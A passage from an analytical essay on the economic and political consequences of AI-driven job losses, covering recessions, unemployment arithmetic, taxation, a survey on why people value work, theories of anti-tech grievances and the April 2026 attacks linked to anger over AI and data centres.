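
A recession could turn slow change into sudden layoffs. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs that earlier automation put at risk. Between 1990 and 2017, 88 per cent of the fall in the share of Americans working in such jobs happened during recessions or in the months around them. Firms under pressure to cut costs apparently made changes they had put off in better years.

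AI companies could cause the next recession, since they have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, the buildings that house their computers. NPR points out that cheap AI would hurt these companies' profits but make it easier for other firms to replace staff. A slump could also leave firms with less money to spend on AI, so the earlier pattern may not repeat itself. If it does, the political effects could be especially bad. Far-right parties gained more after banking crises than after other recessions, possibly because voters thought someone was to blame. People who lost both their savings and their jobs in an AI crash would also easily find someone to blame.

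### Speed and the chance of finding new work

In the formula relating the pace of job losses to peak unemployment, the peak depends on how quickly employers displace people and how quickly those people find other work. So far AI seems to have mainly affected how quickly people find work. Employers have not dismissed many more people, but applicants in exposed occupations have found it harder to get hired. This does limited damage while layoffs are rare. If a recession caused a wave of layoffs, the difficulty of getting hired would make unemployment higher and longer-lasting than the number of layoffs alone would suggest.

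New jobs might not help much if AI could do those as well. Suppose that employers displace a fifth of the labour force and only about 2 per cent of displaced people find work each year, which makes the average wait for a job 50 years. If the losses take two years, 19.6 per cent of the labour force is out of work at the end. If they take ten years, the figure is still 18.1 per cent. Slowing the losses would give governments time to prepare, but it would no longer lower peak unemployment much, because few displaced people would find work in the meantime.

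AI could differ from earlier machines mainly because it might also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work as typists and secretaries. Secretaries and word processor operators are now among the workers most exposed to AI in France. Employers might again find new tasks for people, but only tasks that AI could not do more cheaply.

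The example is extreme. AI still does little of the work that requires someone to be physically present, such as nursing, plumbing or child care, and many displaced office workers could probably move into these jobs. Some would need retraining, and many would earn less. The result might be closer to what happened in American towns hit by Chinese imports than to permanent mass unemployment. Jobs came back to those towns, but most did not go to the workers who had lost theirs.

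### Who would lose out, and whom they would blame

Sri Lanka is a worrying precedent for job losses among young, educated people. The rebels of 1971 were mostly educated young people with few job prospects. A graduate who took out loans to train as a programmer and can't get a first job faces the kind of large gap between expectation and reality that Gurr described. But Spain after 2008 is a closer comparison for rich democracies. At the worst point, more than half of the young people in its labour force were unemployed, many of them graduates, and they mostly responded by occupying squares peacefully and voting for new parties.

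The sex of the workers may also matter. Women make up 63 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million French employees in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 49.5 per cent of all employees (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*). Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. In the United States, anti-government groups multiplied where men lost work but not where women did, and in Mexico job losses seemed to lead to more drug killings when they hit young men with little schooling. An armed group would therefore find fewer likely recruits among laid-off bookkeepers than among laid-off factory workers, though the bookkeepers' votes would count equally.

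It is less clear whether people would know whom to blame. A few AI companies and their leaders are famous, which makes them easier targets than the many interlinked debts behind Russia's unpaid wages. A firm that replaced its call centre with software in a single week would also be an obvious target. But a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether AI, a tariff or a better candidate was responsible. Even Mehdi can't separate these causes with survey data on the whole Canadian labour market.

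People whom nobody hires also have no workplace where they can meet. The same was true of the young Americans who never entered manufacturing and the Russians who left their firms one at a time, and neither group produced a large movement. People who still have jobs are in a better position to act. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, before it had replaced many of them. The first strong political reaction to AI may come from people who are still employed, as with the Swedish workers who feared unemployment.

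### Why this shock could be worse, or milder

Several writers think that AI would weaken ordinary people's political power as well as their incomes. Stephanie Bell and the economist Anton Korinek argued in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that AI could increase inequality and reduce workers' bargaining power, and that both would damage democracy. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so an employer who can use software to do their work can wait out the strike.

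Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended this reasoning to governments in a 2025 series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare AI with oil. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Oil revenue weakens that reason, and many oil states have neglected or repressed their citizens. If most revenue came from AI, rich democracies might gradually do the same.

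The link between oil prices and violence in Colombia gives some support to comparing AI with oil, since AI could also produce great wealth with few workers. But Colombia already had armed groups. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds through a public fund and a generous welfare state. The effects of such wealth seem to depend heavily on the institutions a country already has.

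People without jobs can still put pressure on governments. Argentina's piqueteros had no labour to withhold, but they won concessions by blocking roads. Citizens would also keep their votes, at least at first. The automation of soldiers and police might be a more serious danger, because a government that needed fewer people to enforce its orders would be less vulnerable to the kind of desertion that helped bring down Suharto.

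The main reason to expect a milder shock from AI is economic growth. Germany in 1931 and Argentina in 2001 cut spending during a slump, when lenders had stopped lending to them. If AI replaced workers because it was more productive, output should rise, leaving more income to pay for relief. Fast growth probably helped China get through its state-firm layoffs without a national revolt, though it was not the only reason. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, notes that higher productivity can also increase the demand for labour, and concludes that research can't yet determine the total effect on jobs.

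More output doesn't automatically mean more tax revenue. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, so it collects 24. AI then raises output to 120 but lowers total wages to 45, which leaves profits of 75. Revenue rises only to 24.75, so the government has just 0.75 more to give workers, who have lost 15. If it also taxed profits at 30 per cent, it would collect 36, which is 12 more than before AI and enough to replace four-fifths of the lost wages.

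In that example the country can afford relief only if it changes its tax system. The United States would face a similar choice, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Owners could resist higher taxes on profits or move the profits abroad, and a country that mostly bought its AI from foreign companies might have few profits to tax. American relief arrived within weeks in 2020 because Congress agreed that the emergency was real, but a slow decline in hiring, with disputed causes, might never produce that agreement.

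There is little direct historical evidence about the political effects of job losses from AI. Most of the large studies of extremist votes and revolutions measured falls in output, not in employment. A fall in employment while output rose would be new in a rich democracy, at least on a national scale, and we can't tell from those studies how voters would respond to it.

### Whether an income can replace a job

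Even generous payments might not replace everything people had valued about work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Respondents said why they valued their jobs, and then what share of their pay they would need as a guaranteed income before they would quit.

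About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the money. A third cared most about the work itself, nearly a quarter about the company of other people, and 17 per cent about status. These shares were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers, so low-paid workers also valued their jobs for more than the money.

Most people would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their pay or less, but one worker in five would stay even if offered 120 per cent of their pay. The median worker motivated by money wanted 70 per cent of current pay, and the median worker who cared about the work itself wanted 80 per cent. People who cared most about status would quit for the least, 60 per cent. Of this group, 55 per cent planned to start a business, look for another job or do other formal work, which helps explain the low figure. If AI closed off those alternatives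 too, their answers might be very different.

Jacobs also found that people who worked mainly for the money were generally the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the most in favour of redistribution and of dismantling existing institutions. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" increased most sharply for those who valued their work for other reasons. Jacobs suggests this may help explain why workers who lose out to machines often turn to right-wing populists even where welfare is available.

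The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that a threat from AI changed anyone's politics. Quitting with a guaranteed income is also very different from being laid off. Someone who quits has decided the money is worth it, and can expect friends to be envious rather than sorry. The people of Marienthal lost work and money together, so their withdrawal can't show which loss mattered more.

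Paying people who lose their jobs to AI still seems worthwhile on political grounds. Cuts in public spending increased the Nazi vote, and unemployment insurance reduced crime among laid-off Brazilians. Payments are unlikely to prevent every political reaction, especially from people who had built their lives around an occupation.

### A theory of grievances against AI

The political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage has tried to explain how AI could lead to violence even if no violent group uses it. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances in three areas: the economy, including lost jobs; the power of governments and institutions, including surveillance and the fear that AI will destroy humanity; and people's social and personal lives, including the erosion of communities.

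Veilleux-Lepage argues that an "accountability gap" makes these grievances more dangerous. When software rejects a claim for benefits, the people who designed it may have made the relevant choices months earlier without knowing anything about the claimant, so no one person seems to have made the decision that caused the harm. He expects some people to direct their anger at visible targets instead, such as executives, researchers, local politicians who approve data centres, or the data centres themselves. He also warns about insiders, including workers whom AI has displaced and AI researchers who have come to think their work is wrong.

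In Russia, people who could not name a culprit protested less, so unclear responsibility for job losses from AI might well keep people quiet. In Germany and Indonesia, propaganda or prejudice gave people someone to blame, and they voted for extremists or attacked a minority. Both could happen with AI. Most people might do nothing because responsibility is unclear, while a few choose their own target.

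Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that he built his theory from historical comparisons and a handful of early cases, and has not tested it on representative data. He does not claim to predict when violence will happen or how much there will be. He also considers many complaints about AI legitimate, and thinks treating critics as a security threat would make violence more likely.

### The attacks of April 2026

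On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a local data centre. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers".

Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the federal complaint, he then went to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill the people inside. Investigators reported finding a list of AI executives and investors, and writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. As of June, no court had tested these allegations.

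The reported motives for the two attacks were a data centre and fear of extinction, so they are weak evidence about what job losses would do. The attacks show that people can become angry enough about AI to attempt murder even without mass unemployment. Individuals carried out both attacks, and acting alone takes far less organisation than forming a militia or even rioting.

Abrams thinks violence against technology is accelerating, and adds a third case. In June the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack an event at the White House with explosive drones. An affidavit alleged that one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres using up local water. Three cases in a few months are too few to establish a trend, and the third has only a slight link to AI.

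### Peaceful opposition to data centres

Most opposition to data centres has been peaceful. Abrams points out that many of Gibson's constituents spoke out against the project he had backed, and only one person turned to violence. Fourteen American states were considering a pause on new data centres by June 2026. Abrams argues that such measures could relieve some of the pressure behind the violence, and calls local opposition to data centres a rare point of agreement between voters of both parties.

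Americans who are angry about AI can also vote, which farm labourers in 1830 could not. We don't know whether that prevents attacks. Gibson's opponents could lobby the council and vote, and someone still shot at his house. A town can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but that would do little to protect jobs, because no local vote can stop an employer from using software that runs on computers in another state.
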